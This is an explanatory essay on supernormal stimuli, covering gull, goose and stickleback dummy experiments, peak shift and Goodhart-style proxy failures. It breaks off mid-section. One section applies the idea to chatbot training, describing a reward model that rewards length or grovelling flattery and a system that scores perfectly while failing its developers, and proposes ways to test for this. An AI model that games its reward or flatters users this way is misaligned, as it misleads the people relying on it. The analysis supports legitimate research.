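# Supernormal stimuli as a model of how proxies come apart from what they were selected to track

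## What a supernormal stimulus is, and what the model claims

A goose that sees an egg outside its nest rolls the egg back in with its bill. According to a biology textbook from Macmillan, a goose makes the same movements to retrieve a soccer ball, and it responds more strongly to the ball than to an egg. Biologists call the ball a supernormal stimulus, or superstimulus, because it draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved.

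The idea comes from ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural conditions, and goes back to work that the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen and the Austrian Konrad Lorenz began in the 1930s. The psychologist Deirdre Barrett, in The Scientist's *Supernormal Stimuli*, applies it to people, and explains that candy and pornography attract us because they exaggerate things that human instincts developed to pursue. Writers on AI extend the idea further, treating the goose and the ball as a small model of a general failure, in which a process builds a system that follows a cue, and the cue later stops tracking whatever made it worth following.

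### The vocabulary

An inborn response depends on only a few of the features an animal can see or hear. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these features "sign stimuli". The male three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose belly turns red in spring, attacked crude models with red undersides, while lifelike models without the red had little or no effect. Lorenz had found that a hen will run to rescue a chick when she hears its distress call from behind a screen, but ignores a chick struggling in plain view under a glass dome, because her response depends on the call and not on the sight of the chick.

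Responses like these can be exploited, because an object can have more of the sign stimulus than any real rival or egg. The philosopher Nathan Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, lists some ways to make such an object. One can exaggerate a single feature, or a relation between features, as dolls, teddy bears and certain cartoon characters do. One can also combine several features whose effects add up, until the total effect exceeds that of almost any natural object.

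Applying the idea beyond animals requires three more general terms. An *optimizer* is a process, such as natural selection, a market or a training algorithm, that selects among variants by some measure. The *criterion* is that measure, such as reproductive success or a training score. The *proxy* is the cue or measure that the selected system follows, which tracked the criterion under past conditions.

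Cofnas retells an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske that clearly separates the criterion from the proxy. Certain marine bacteria do best in water with little oxygen, and they find it with tiny internal magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the pull toward magnetic north also points downwards, away from the oxygen-rich surface, so a bacterium that follows it reaches the low-oxygen water it needs. If the bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same pull takes it up to the surface. Its machinery works as before, but the link between magnetism and oxygen has changed.

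*Decoupling* is the point at which more of the proxy no longer brings more of the criterion. The bacterium reaches this point without an exaggerated cue, because the direction of the pull misleads it. A supernormal stimulus reaches it, if at all, by exceeding the *natural range*, the values of the cue that occurred while selection or training was shaping the response.

A soccer ball is clearly outside the natural range of egg sizes a goose encounters. Other cases are less clear. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* reports experiments in which cichlid fish that live in empty snail shells chose among printed replicas, the most extreme of which was three standard deviations above the population average. The most common pattern of preference was open-ended, with no sign of a turning point at the top of the scale. The researchers left the formal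 test for supernormal stimuli to future work because a shell that extreme could occur in nature, though rarely.

A proxy can still track what it was selected to track outside the natural range. An egg slightly bigger than any that geese have laid before might still hold a healthy gosling, whereas a soccer ball never will. So a preference for something outside the natural range isn't, by itself, evidence that the proxy has failed.

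The strength of a cue is also distinct from its frequency. Lorenz described what happens when someone shuts a cat in a room and lets in live mice, which cannot escape, one after another. The cat eats several, then kills a few without eating them, then catches mice and lets them go, and finally only stalks them. Cofnas treats this as a separate kind of mismatch, in which the cue, an ordinary mouse, has normal strength but appears far more often than the cat's drives evolved to handle.

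### The four steps

With those words in hand, the model is short.

1. An optimizer selects by a criterion. Natural selection favoured geese that left more surviving offspring.
2. The selected system follows a cue that tracked the criterion. Large round things lying near a goose's nest were nearly always its eggs, so a goose that fetched them saved its young.
3. The environment, or someone in it, supplies the cue beyond its natural range. An experimenter puts down a soccer ball.
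4. The response follows the cue and not the criterion. The goose responds more strongly to the ball, and no gosling comes of it.

The last part is surprising because a goose might just as well ignore an object so far out of the ordinary, as animals do with plenty of odd objects. The University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs* recounts that gulls on the Dutch island of Terschelling cared little about the colour or spots on dummy eggs and would not fetch a flat one, but made great efforts to fetch a big one with rounded corners. Exaggeration only works on a feature that the response depends on, so somebody has to find out which feature that is rather than guess from what looks striking to a human observer.

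Lorenz and Tinbergen explained such results by an "innate releasing mechanism", something like a filter in the nervous system that picks out a few relevant stimuli. *Innate releasing mechanisms and fixed action patterns*, a review mainly of insect song, describes a surge of papers on such mechanisms in the 1950s and early 1960s, after which vertebrate researchers lost enthusiasm for them. The four steps don't require this filter, only a response that keeps rising as the cue increases, whatever mechanism produces it.

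The supernormal stimulus model resembles Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The model is narrower because it includes the further claim that whoever follows a proxy will respond more strongly to an exaggerated version than to the real thing, and many measures fail without this happening.

### Strong response, harm and manufacture

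Popular accounts tend to add to the definition that a supernormal stimulus is harmful and that it is a modern invention. LessWrong's *Superstimuli*, a reference page on a web forum about reasoning and AI, describes superstimuli as modern inventions that meet human desires more fully than ancestral life could, at the expense of survival, reproduction or some other goal. Its example is the candy bar, from a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky. On that account, a candy bar draws a strong response, harms the person who eats it, and is made by a company. It is a poor example because it has all three features, which gives readers no reason to ask whether they have to occur together.

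Supernormal stimuli don't have to be harmful or designed to exploit the response they trigger. A goose that tries to roll a soccer ball into its nest wastes some effort but probably suffers no other harm, and the ball's maker intended it for sport. Teddy bears exaggerate infant features, but it would be hard to show that they harm anyone.

Cofnas argues that harm should not be part of the definition of evolutionary mismatch. He defines mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing the effects that selection favoured it for, or makes it worse at producing them. An earlier definition, by Lloyd and colleagues, counted only detrimental cases. Cofnas objects that whether a mismatch is harmful should be investigated, not settled by definition. Mice, for example, may have mechanisms for escaping from cats. In a place without cats, those mechanisms no longer do what they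 evolved to do, but the mice are better off. The same reasoning applies to superstimuli. Evidence that a superstimulus draws a stronger response than the natural object does not show whether the response harms the responder.

Harm can also arrive by a side road. Cofnas suggests that the suburban lawn is a superstimulus for people, greener and more even than the savannah grassland that humans seem to have evolved to find safe. He then points out that lawns get that way through fertilizers and herbicides, and that researchers have associated one common herbicide with reduced sperm quality and a higher risk of miscarriage. If so, the damage comes from the chemistry, and a lawn that stayed just as green without it would be as attractive and do no harm. (The lawn is an argued case more than a measured one. The study behind it asked children and adults to rate photographs of different environments,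 and the step from there to lawns is an inference.)

Some supernormal stimuli are made deliberately. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* gives the example of chocolate, whose producers tuned their recipes for maximal effect. Others are accidental, such as the discarded beer bottles that Australian beetles try to mate with. Many products fall between these cases. Nobody planned them as superstimuli, but they survived because customers kept choosing them, which can happen without anyone understanding what cue the product exaggerates.

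### Two applications to AI

People apply the supernormal stimulus model to AI in two ways, and both depend on how developers train chatbots. A chatbot starts out as a language model, a network trained to predict the next word across a very large body of text. This makes it fluent but not especially helpful. So developers have people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. After collecting many thousands of these picks, they train another network, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model gives each answer to a question a single number, and training adjusts it until the answers people picked get higher numbers than the ones they passed over. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model toward the kinds of answers that scored well. Developers use a reward model for this because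 no team of people could read all the answers that the language model writes during training.

The reward model also relies on cues. If raters tended to pick longer answers because those were usually more thorough, the reward model might learn to score answers by length. This would do little harm among answers like the ones the raters compared, which are the reward model's natural range. But the training algorithm reinforces any answer that scores highly, and it may well produce answers longer and emptier than any the raters saw.

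An *engagement signal* is a record of use, such as clicks, time spent or return visits, that a company takes as a cruder measure of value to the user. It is easy to collect in large amounts without asking users for their opinions. It is often a fair guide because people return to things that help them, but they also return to things that don't, such as slot machines. A company can train a system on engagement directly, or it can release two versions of a product and keep the one that people use more. In the second case, the company's testing is the optimizer.

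In one application of the superstimulus model, people are the cue-followers and AI systems make the exaggerated cues. The optimizer that shaped the human response is natural selection, together with a lifetime of learning among other people. Praise and close attention take effort to give, so it is plausible that they carried some information about the giver's regard. A chatbot can produce them in any amount. The model predicts that people will prefer, and return to, answers with more agreement and warmth than any friend would offer, even past the point where the answers do them any good. Testing this requires trials with human subjects, records of real use, and a separate measure of how users fare, because a preference for flattering answers would show a strong response but not whether it is harmful. Whether a company meant to produce the flattery is a separate question that requires evidence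 about the company's decisions. Lorenz's cat is also a relevant caution here. A chatbot that is no warmer than a kind friend, but is available at every hour, makes the cue more frequent without making it stronger, and a trial that compares gushing answers with plain ones would miss that effect.

In the other application, the AI system is the cue-follower and training is the optimizer. Human weaknesses need not be involved. The prediction is that a network will respond more strongly to some inputs outside its training data than to any genuine example, and that a system that learned to pursue a proxy will keep pursuing it after the proxy and the criterion diverge. To test this, researchers can search for such inputs, or track the training score alongside an independent measure of quality and see whether the two diverge. Unlike natural selection in the goose's case, developers have a purpose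 behind their criterion, such as useful and truthful answers. The training score is already a stand-in for that purpose, so a system can fail its developers while scoring perfectly in training.

Tinbergen's paper gives some reason for caution about this second use. He held that sign stimuli govern only innate behaviour, and that conditioned animals come to respond to many more details. As part of his evidence, he cited an experiment by the zoologist Alfred Seitz in which a male cichlid reared in isolation would court a silvery ball, while males that grew up with their own species courted only live females. A trained network seems more like the experienced fish than the isolated one, so by analogy, enough varied training should make it harder to fool. But Tinbergen admitted that his evidence was scanty, and fish differ from neural networks, so the analogy can't settle the matter.

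The two applications are easy to confuse because a single flattering chatbot could be an instance of either. The raters may like flattery, in which case the reward model has learned their preference correctly. Or they may like a little courtesy, and the reward model gives its highest scores to grovelling that none of them would have picked. One way to tell is to show the high-scoring answers to the raters. If they prefer those answers, the raters are responding to the exaggerated cue. If they are put off by them while the score stays high, the reward model is the one responding to it.

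## Experiments with dummies: gulls, eggs and butterflies

A newly hatched herring gull doesn't have to learn to peck at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. The pecking prompts the parent to bring up food. The chick will also peck at painted cardboard, so researchers can vary the cardboard to find out what the pecking depends on.

Experimenters make a set of models, or dummies, that differ in only one feature, show each to a chick for the same length of time, and count the pecks. Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), did this with laughing gulls, a North American species. He held each flat painted model in front of a chick for a minute and moved it slightly. A complete head drew an average of 19.2 pecks from his ten chicks, a bill with no head 7.1, and a head with no bill 1.1. The bill matters more than the rest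 of the head, but both matter, because the complete head drew more than twice the 8.2 pecks that the two parts drew in total when shown separately.

It is hard to change one feature of a dummy while holding everything else fixed. A chick pecks less as a session goes on, so the model it sees first has an advantage, and Hailman shuffled the order to even this out. Changing one feature also tends to change another. Delius and Thompson, in *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks* (1970), let chicks walk towards one of two lit panels, and in their first experiment paired four brightnesses of red with four of green. The chicks chose red in between 69% and 81% of its trials at every brightness. They chose green in 31% of its trials at its brightest, 6% when it was dimmed a step, and 31% again when it was dimmed further. Walking to a light isn't begging, but the same problem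 applies to experiments with dummies. A researcher who compares a red bill with a green one might get a different result with a brighter or dimmer green.

Even a perfect dummy experiment shows only which features drive a response, not how much the response harms the animal in nature. A chick in a test box gets no food from the cardboard head or any other object the researcher holds up, so it loses nothing by preferring one to another.

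Finding out what a behaviour is for takes a different kind of experiment from finding out what triggers it. In *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962) studied both questions in the gull's habit of carrying off the empty shell soon after a chick hatches. When they studied its function, they found that crows and herring gulls discover white eggs more readily than normally coloured ones. Most of the famous work on supernormal stimuli covers only what triggers a behaviour.

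### The red patch

Tinbergen described an early test by the ornithologist F. Goethe, who showed herring gull chicks two stuffed heads, one with its red patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks that he had taken from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Tinbergen thought Goethe had proved the effect of the patch but wanted someone to try other colours.

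Tinbergen's own version used cardboard heads with yellow bills and patches of various colours. In the data he first published, in Dutch in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited*. Biologists nevertheless often cite the experiment as showing that chicks prefer red.

Tinbergen attributed this to a mistake in his procedure. He had shown the red-patched model more often than the others, and chicks lose interest in what they have seen many times, so the figure for red was too low. He corrected the data using a separate test of red against black, and red then ranked first. According to a news story on Blipfoto's *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*, he stated the correction in 1949, but his books of 1951 and 1953 omitted it and presented the result as if it came from unmodified data.

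The original figures survived at Leiden University, where Tinbergen had worked and where Carel ten Cate later studied animal behaviour. Machteld, a former doctoral student of ten Cate's, believes they reached him in a set of drawers from Tinbergen's old office, but is not sure. In an essay on the affair, ten Cate traced how the story changed in small ways from one publication to the next, until Tinbergen was giving a different account of when and how he had done the experiment and what he had found. Ten Cate also discusses whether Tinbergen's expectations had shaped the retelling.

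His group reran the experiment twice. They first used replicas of the original models and repeated the original mistake of showing red more often than the others. Red again failed to rank first. They then ran the experiment that Tinbergen later described but never carried out, showing every model equally often. This time the chicks pecked most at red, and the order of the other models stayed the same. The group also confirmed that red had ranked lower before because the extra showings made the chicks' interest in it fall disproportionately.

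Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, and the mistake was leaving it out of the later accounts. A reader of the 1953 book would have reached a correct conclusion about gulls but misunderstood the evidence for it.

The dispute was over which patch colour works best, and the black and red patches were both ordinary in size. It doesn't affect the case people usually have in mind when they cite gull chicks as an example of supernormal stimuli, because the exaggerated stimulus in that case came from other experiments.

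### The rod with three white bands

In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck published a longer study of begging in herring gull chicks, in which they changed the model's shape as well as its colours. Chicks pecked more at a head with a long, narrow bill than at a normal one. The most effective object they found was a long, thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, which looked little like a gull but drew more pecks than a realistic head.

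Their explanation was that a hatchling crouches in the nest underneath its parent, so it may first see the bill from below. From there the bill looks narrow, and the red patch looks like a long red streak. If chicks evolved to aim at that streak, a red rod gives them more of it than any parent could. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the white bands helped by adding contrast.

If this is right, the rod exaggerates a natural feature and so fits the definition of a supernormal stimulus. But Tinbergen and Perdeck ran no statistical tests on the preference, and apparently nobody tested the explanation for more than fifty years. In a Cardiff University thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested the preference statistically and also tested the explanation, using a close relative of the herring gull that has the same yellow bill and red patch.

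She hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that they had never seen a parent, and gave each of them a rod, a card model of a head in profile, and a card model of a head seen from underneath. In 30 seconds the rod drew 21.7 pecks on average, the profile 17.1, and the view from below 16.2. The preference for the rod was real. The explanation did badly, because if the rod works by resembling a bill seen from below, an actual picture of a bill from below ought to beat the profile, and it didn't. (The chicks did aim more accurately at the patch on it. Perhaps they are attuned to that angle in some way, but not in the way that Tinbergen and Perdeck proposed.)

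Ross-Smith also tested the rod's features separately. She showed 22 chicks the ordinary profile head, the rod, and four heads that each had one of the rod's features.

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a bill twice as long | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and yellow patch | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes over the patch | 17.1 |
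| Rod | 20.9 |

Length and thinness, the features that the view from below was meant to explain, added almost nothing. Most of the gain came from the stripes. The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, and the rod's advantage over the head was 10.5, so in this case the effects of the features seem simply to add.

The white stripes don't easily fit the usual description of a supernormal stimulus as an exaggerated version of the real thing. No gull has white stripes on its bill, so a chick that pecks harder because of them isn't, in any obvious sense, responding to more of something its parents have.

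The chicks may take the rod for food. Young gulls eat a lot of worms and small fish, and Ross-Smith found reddish, segmented ragworms in the food that parents on her island regurgitated. She cites an earlier observation that chicks give their peeping calls to model heads but stay fairly quiet in front of rods, even while pecking them vigorously. If the chicks do take the rod for food, it may be a decent imitation of a worm, and comparing it with a parent's head means comparing two different responses. She could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how a chick's nervous system is put together and was never useful.

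The size of the effect is also less settled than the textbook version suggests. The rod beat the ordinary head by about a quarter in one of Ross-Smith's experiments and by a factor of two in another. In a third, the figures were 21.95 and 20.09, not a significant difference. Most of the other models in that third experiment combined three of the rod's features, and she suspects that so many attractive objects raised the chicks' pecking at everything, including the ordinary head. The chicks' preference for the rod is still a preference, but its size varies too much with the other models in the session to be given as a single number.

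Exaggerating a feature did not always increase pecking. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the rod from 1 to 12 millimetres, pecking rose from 13.3 at the thinnest to about 18.6 at 3 and 4.5 millimetres, then fell to 15.7 at the thickest. Rods striped along their whole length generally drew no more pecking than rods with three stripes at the end. Similarly, on her model heads, small red patches drew less pecking than medium and large ones, which did equally well and were both within the normal range for adults. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* also kept to natural sizes, but reports that differences in patch size strongly affected how hard chicks begged. Both results can be true if the response rises over the lower part of the range and then levels off.

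### Other species, and older chicks

Hailman included a long, thin bill in his laughing gull experiments because it had worked so well on herring gulls. Chicks pecked it 20.7 times a minute, against 26.8 for the normal bill. With nine chicks the difference was not significant, so the long bill may have been slightly worse or just as good, but nothing suggests it was better. The chicks pecked it both at the tip and about halfway along, perhaps because the normal distance from the head still affected where they aimed. Short and rounded bills each drew only about 10 pecks a minute.

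Hailman concluded that herring gull chicks peck more at a long, thin bill than at a normal one, but that laughing gull and European black-headed gull chicks don't. He called such comparisons between species tentative because the researchers had used different techniques and chicks of different ages. Ross-Smith, citing Hailman's later work, counts laughing gulls among the species that do show a supernormal pecking response. Neither the laughing gull nor the black-headed gull has a red patch on its bill, so if they share the response, it probably didn't evolve as a way of finding the patch.

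Quine and Cullen (1964), in *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, found an even odder result in terns, which are relatives of gulls. Chicks pecked more at a red beak with a black tip, which is the winter pattern, than at a plain red beak, which is what their parents have in the breeding season. They also pecked more when a beak had a contrasting spot or a model fish hanging from it, and they liked blue and silver as well as red. Quine and Cullen argued that some of this selectiveness, such as the strong response to blue, could well be an adaptation to being fed fish, while the response to movement has more to do with how eyes work in general.

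The black tip and the rod's white bands are better described as differences from the parent's bill than as exaggerations of it. Both create contrast, and young birds may notice any sharp edge. That would be enough to make a strange object more effective than a parent, even if the object had none of the parent's features.

All these chicks were very young, and the response changes after hatching. Ross-Smith compared flat card heads with solid models and real heads, using chicks that had spent some time with their parents. The flat heads worked well on the lightest chicks, presumably the youngest, and less well on heavier ones, while the solid models and real heads worked better on heavier chicks than on lighter ones. She thinks the older chicks had learned what a gull looks like. Chicks hatch willing to peck at a wide range of things and quickly narrow that range, which is probably useful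 because they have to recognise their own parents and get to the food before their siblings do.

Incubator chicks up to two days old pecked more at the rod as they got older, and the rod's advantage over the model heads grew, so experience doesn't simply remove the preference. Better coordination and more hunger could explain at least part of the increase in pecking. These chicks had no parents to learn from, so the results don't show how a week in the nest would have affected the preference. The growing advantage does count against Tinbergen and Perdeck's claim that the preference was useful only at the very first feeding.

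(Psychologists have a separate name, peak shift, for the case in which an animal acquires its preference for an exaggerated stimulus through training.)

### Eggs, wings and red bellies

Egg experiments come closer to the ordinary idea of exaggeration. Tinbergen noted that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate rounded objects of all sorts, within very wide limits of size and colour. This tolerance is a weaker result than a preference, because a bird that will sit on anything round might still prefer its own eggs.

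The oystercatcher is the standard example of a bird that prefers an exaggerated egg to its own. Offered both its own egg and a giant dummy, it tries to sit on the dummy. Ross-Smith lists oystercatchers, greylag geese, pied flycatchers and herring gulls among the birds that respond supernormally to eggs of particular sizes or colours, and for herring gulls she cites work that Gerard Baerends and R. H. Drent published in 1982. The big dummy with rounded corners that the Terschelling gulls strained to fetch combined an exaggerated feature with one that was merely different. It was larger than any real egg, which mattered to the gulls, but they mostly overlooked its wrong shape.

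Size is a good feature for this purpose because it has a natural scale. A researcher can say how much larger an egg is than any the species lays, but not how much more gull-like three white bands are than none.

Males of the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly, respond to the flashing of a female's wings as she flies. In experiments that D. Magnus published in 1958, the males responded more strongly when the flashes were more frequent than in nature. This is probably the purest exaggeration among the classic cases, because the preferred stimulus differs from the real one only in flash frequency.

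Tinbergen's sticklebacks appear in the same lists, but mostly shouldn't. The red underside did more than provoke attacks. When Tinbergen replaced a male with a red model in its territory, the neighbour took noticeably longer to invade, while a neutral model made hardly any difference. Females followed only red models. A male that Tinbergen had reared alone responded in the same ways before it had ever seen another stickleback.

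Tinbergen's stickleback experiments gave strong results about sign stimuli, but they compared models that had the normal red spring colour with models that lacked it. They didn't show that the fish preferred a crude red model to a live rival, or a redder belly to a normal one.

The courtship experiments also show how little of a fish another fish needs to see before it responds, but not that it prefers the altered object to the natural one. Males courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly, like that of a female full of eggs, and mostly ignored a dead stickleback with a flat one. They also courted other males that Tinbergen had overfed until they bulged. The same model set off fighting when he held it head down and courtship when he held it head up. Ross-Smith lists sticklebacks among the animals with supernormal responses, but she cites later work on their preference for red, not Tinbergen's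 experiments.

### Where the retellings go too far

The evidence supports fairly well the general claim that simple objects can trigger a whole response, and that some trigger it better than the most realistic models. Herring gull chicks prefer a red patch when the models get equal exposure. Tinbergen and Perdeck found that the banded rod draws a stronger response than a model head in herring gulls, and Ross-Smith found the same in most experiments with lesser black-backed gulls.

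Textbooks simplify these findings. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* states that the red dot was necessary for chicks to peck, but Goethe's chicks pecked 26 times at a head without one, and laughing gulls feed their young without a red dot. The same page adds that a pencil with a red eraser drew a stronger response than an accurate head with no red dot. That may be true, but the head in that comparison lacks the feature that matters most to a herring gull chick. The result shows that red is important, but not that chicks respond more strongly to a pencil than to a parent.

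A live parent is harder to beat than any of these models because it lowers its head to the chick and gives the long, falling "mew" call that accompanies feeding. A card head on a stick does neither. The rod's advantage over card is well tested, but Ross-Smith didn't run the experiment in the popular version, in which a chick would turn from its mother to a painted knitting needle.

Such a preference could plausibly harm a chick, but so far this is only an argument. Ross-Smith suggests that white stripes on a parent's bill might be bad for the chick because it would use energy on pecking and be slow to switch its attention from the bill to the food. Testing this would require painting stripes on the bills of nesting adults and weighing their young.

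## Theory: why responses run past the natural range

No gull has ever had a thin red bill with white stripes, so natural selection never shaped how chicks respond to one. A theory of supernormal stimuli has to explain why a response so often keeps rising beyond the range where selection acted on it. It also has to explain why the benefit stops rising, which is a separate problem.

### Selection acts only on what animals meet

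*A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli* (Staddon, 1975) explains the rising response without assuming anything about nervous systems. Selection removes only the errors animals make, and they can make errors only about things they encounter.

An imaginary ground-nesting bird lays eggs 4 to 6 centimetres long. The smallest eggs seldom hatch, and most pebbles near the nest are smaller still, so a bird that favours the larger of two round objects spends less time on objects that won't hatch. Selection therefore strengthens the preference for size. Suppose one bird's response keeps growing with size indefinitely, while another's grows up to 6 centimetres and then falls. Neither bird ever has to choose between objects longer than 6 centimetres, so both make the same choices and raise the same number of chicks, and selection can't favour either.

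This explains how an open-ended preference can survive, but the bird with the falling response would survive just as well. Birds might have the open-ended preference because it is simpler. Taking the bigger object needs only a comparison, whereas a preference that falls above 6 centimetres needs some internal standard of size. Unreliable perception might also be a reason. A response that peaks at 6 centimetres hardly changes near its peak, so the bird will often confuse a good egg with a slightly worse one. A bird whose response peaks at 9 centimetres will make that mistake less often, even though it will never find an egg that long.

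The argument works best for features like size, where natural stimuli already vary and more is usually better. It explains less about why Ross-Smith's chicks liked white stripes. If no parent has stripes, selection does not constrain how chicks respond to them, so the strong response needs a different explanation.

### Peak shift

A similar effect appears within a single animal's lifetime, when it learns that one stimulus brings food and a similar one doesn't. For *Effects of Discrimination Training on Stimulus Generalization* (1959), H. M. Hanson trained pigeons to peck for food at a disc lit at 550 nanometres, a yellowish green. Pigeons trained on that light alone later pecked most at 550. Other pigeons also learned that a slightly yellower light, such as 560 nanometres, brought no food. When Hanson tested them on a range of colours, they pecked most at about 540, which had never brought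 them food either. This shift of the strongest response beyond the rewarded stimulus, away from the unrewarded one, is called *peak shift*.

The psychologist Kenneth Spence had proposed a mechanism in 1937 that accounts for the shift. A reward builds up a tendency to respond, strongest at the rewarded stimulus and weaker on either side. A missing reward builds up a tendency to hold back, centred on the unrewarded stimulus. The animal's response is the difference between the two. (The curve of response strength as a stimulus moves away from the trained one is called a *generalization gradient*.)

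For example, suppose the rewarded stimulus is at 0 and the unrewarded one is at −1. Let excitation be exp(−x²/2), a bell curve centered on 0, and inhibition be half of exp(−(x+1)²/2), a bell curve half as high centered on −1.

| Stimulus x | Excitation | Inhibition | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
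| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The net response peaks at about 0.29, beyond any stimulus that was rewarded. A small step to the right of 0 reduces excitation almost not at all, because the excitation curve is at its peak and nearly flat there. The same step reduces inhibition a good deal, because the inhibition curve is sloping down at that point. The stimulus that produces the strongest response is therefore always a little further from the unrewarded stimulus than the rewarded one is.

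The model also predicts a smaller shift when the two stimuli are further apart. With the unrewarded stimulus at −2, the peak moves only to 0.11. Hanson's pigeons showed the same pattern. But the subtraction wrongly predicts a lower peak after discrimination training, with a response of 0.74 compared with the full strength of 1.00 in an animal that has never met the unrewarded stimulus. Hanson found the reverse. His discrimination-trained pigeons pecked more at their shifted peak than the others did at 550 nm.

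Peak shift is also too small to explain the more extreme supernormal stimuli, such as the giant egg that an oystercatcher tries to sit on. Doubling the inhibition moves the peak to only 0.54, and at x = 2 the response has fallen almost to the level of the unrewarded stimulus.

The shift is not necessarily a mistake. If a stimulus at 0 is good and one at −1 is bad, an animal with imperfect eyesight has some reason to prefer one at 0.3, because it is less likely to confuse it with the bad one. The preference is a mistake only if something at 0.3 is worse than it looks.

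### Preferences as a by-product of recognition

*Selection of Exaggerated Male Traits by Female Aesthetic Senses* (Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak, 1993) tested whether exaggerated preferences would appear in a system that had evolved only for recognition. Enquist and Arak modelled females as small artificial neural networks. Each network received a crude picture of a bird on a grid of detectors and output the strength of its response. Over many generations, Enquist and Arak changed the connections at random and kept the networks that best separated long-tailed males of their own species from other patterns. The surviving networks tended to respond more strongly to some exaggerated patterns than to the males they had evolved to recognise. When the males could evolve too, their appearance moved towards those patterns.

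A single artificial neuron shows why responses can run past the natural range. It multiplies its input by a weight and adds a constant. Suppose its output should be 0 when the input is 1, and 1 when the input is 2. A weight of 1 and a constant of −1 give exactly these outputs. The neuron then outputs 2 for an input of 3, and 9 for an input of 10. Training only required it to separate 1 from 2, and the easiest way to do that was a line that keeps rising as the input grows.

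Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A Century of Generalization*, compared this kind of theory with many animal experiments. They found that the shape of the gradient depends on what the experimenter varies. For a stimulus dimension like wavelength, the gradient is usually bell-shaped, with peak shift after discrimination training. For intensity, such as loudness, the response often keeps rising past the trained value. This makes sense if a new wavelength excites different receptors, while a louder sound excites the same receptors more. Ghirlanda and Enquist found similar patterns in learned and inherited responses, so they treated supernormal stimuli and peak shift as closely related.

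Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford (1995), in *An Exaggerated Preference for Simple Neural Network Models of Signal Evolution?*, objected that the network models are too simple to represent a real animal's recognition system. The objection has some force, because the results depend on how the modeller sets up the task. If no training picture activates a particular detector, its connection keeps its random initial strength, so a tail long enough to reach that detector might raise or lower the response. If the training pictures include some males with overlong tails that the network has to reject, the preference for long tails should weaken or disappear.

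The models show that a simple recognition task can produce exaggerated preferences that serve no special purpose, but they can't show that gulls or butterflies acquired their preferences this way. An animal that sees thousands of varied objects in a lifetime faces many more constraints than a network trained on a few patterns, and laughing gull chicks showed no preference for Hailman's long bill.

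### A correlation of 0.99 and a value of −15

This concerns only the strength of the response. Whether the response benefits the animal depends on how the cue relates to the criterion outside the natural range.

Suppose an animal's response to a cue equals the cue's strength, s, and the true value of the object is s − 0.05s². When the cue is weak, the squared term is small, so value rises almost as fast as the response. If the natural values of s are spread evenly from 0 to 6, the correlation between response and value is about 0.99. A straight line fitted over this range would predict value to within 0.3.

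Value peaks at 5 when s = 10, the point of decoupling. The object is worth nothing at s = 20, and at s = 30 it does harm, with a value of −15. The researcher's straight line predicts about +21 at s = 30, where the response is five times as strong as it was to the best natural object.

The near-perfect correlation did not show that value would eventually stop rising, because it only describes the interval from 0 to 6. The data in that interval could look almost the same if value kept rising forever. More data from inside the range would measure the slight curve more precisely, but extending the curve to 30 would still require an assumption.

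With the same numbers, an animal could also follow the cue to more than twice its natural maximum and be no worse off. The best natural object, at s = 6, is worth 4.2, and everything between 6 and 14 is worth at least that much.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures of proxies by cause. In a *regressional* failure, the proxy is noisy, so the candidate with the highest score probably had some luck. In an *extremal* failure, selection reaches values outside the range where the proxy tracked the goal, as in the example with s. In a *causal* failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal, as when a child warms a thermometer on a radiator to get out of school. In an *adversarial* failure, using the proxy gives other parties a reason to manipulate it.

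Supernormal stimuli fit best under extremal failure, because the stimulus lies beyond the values that shaped the response. The goose and the soccer ball also involve a causal failure. A real egg looks the way it does because a goose laid it, but people can give a ball or a plaster egg similar features. This failure doesn't require an extreme stimulus, since a plaster egg of ordinary size would also fool the goose. If a company tunes a product to whatever people respond to most, the failure becomes adversarial as well.

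The distinction matters for preventing the failure, because limiting the cue to its natural range would rule out the giant egg but not the plaster one.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, classify these failures differently. They describe regressional and extremal failures as problems of inference, in which nothing in the world has to change, and causal and adversarial failures as problems of control, in which trying to raise the proxy changes the world. They also argue that the difference shrinks once somebody acts on a faulty inference. For example, a robot that acts on a bad estimate causes a failure itself.

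### Noise, and errors with heavy tails

Ordinary noise can't turn a good proxy into a harmful one. Suppose a score is the true value plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread and an average of zero. Then a candidate's expected value is half its score, so a higher score always means a higher expected value. With noisier scores, the fraction falls below a half but stays positive.

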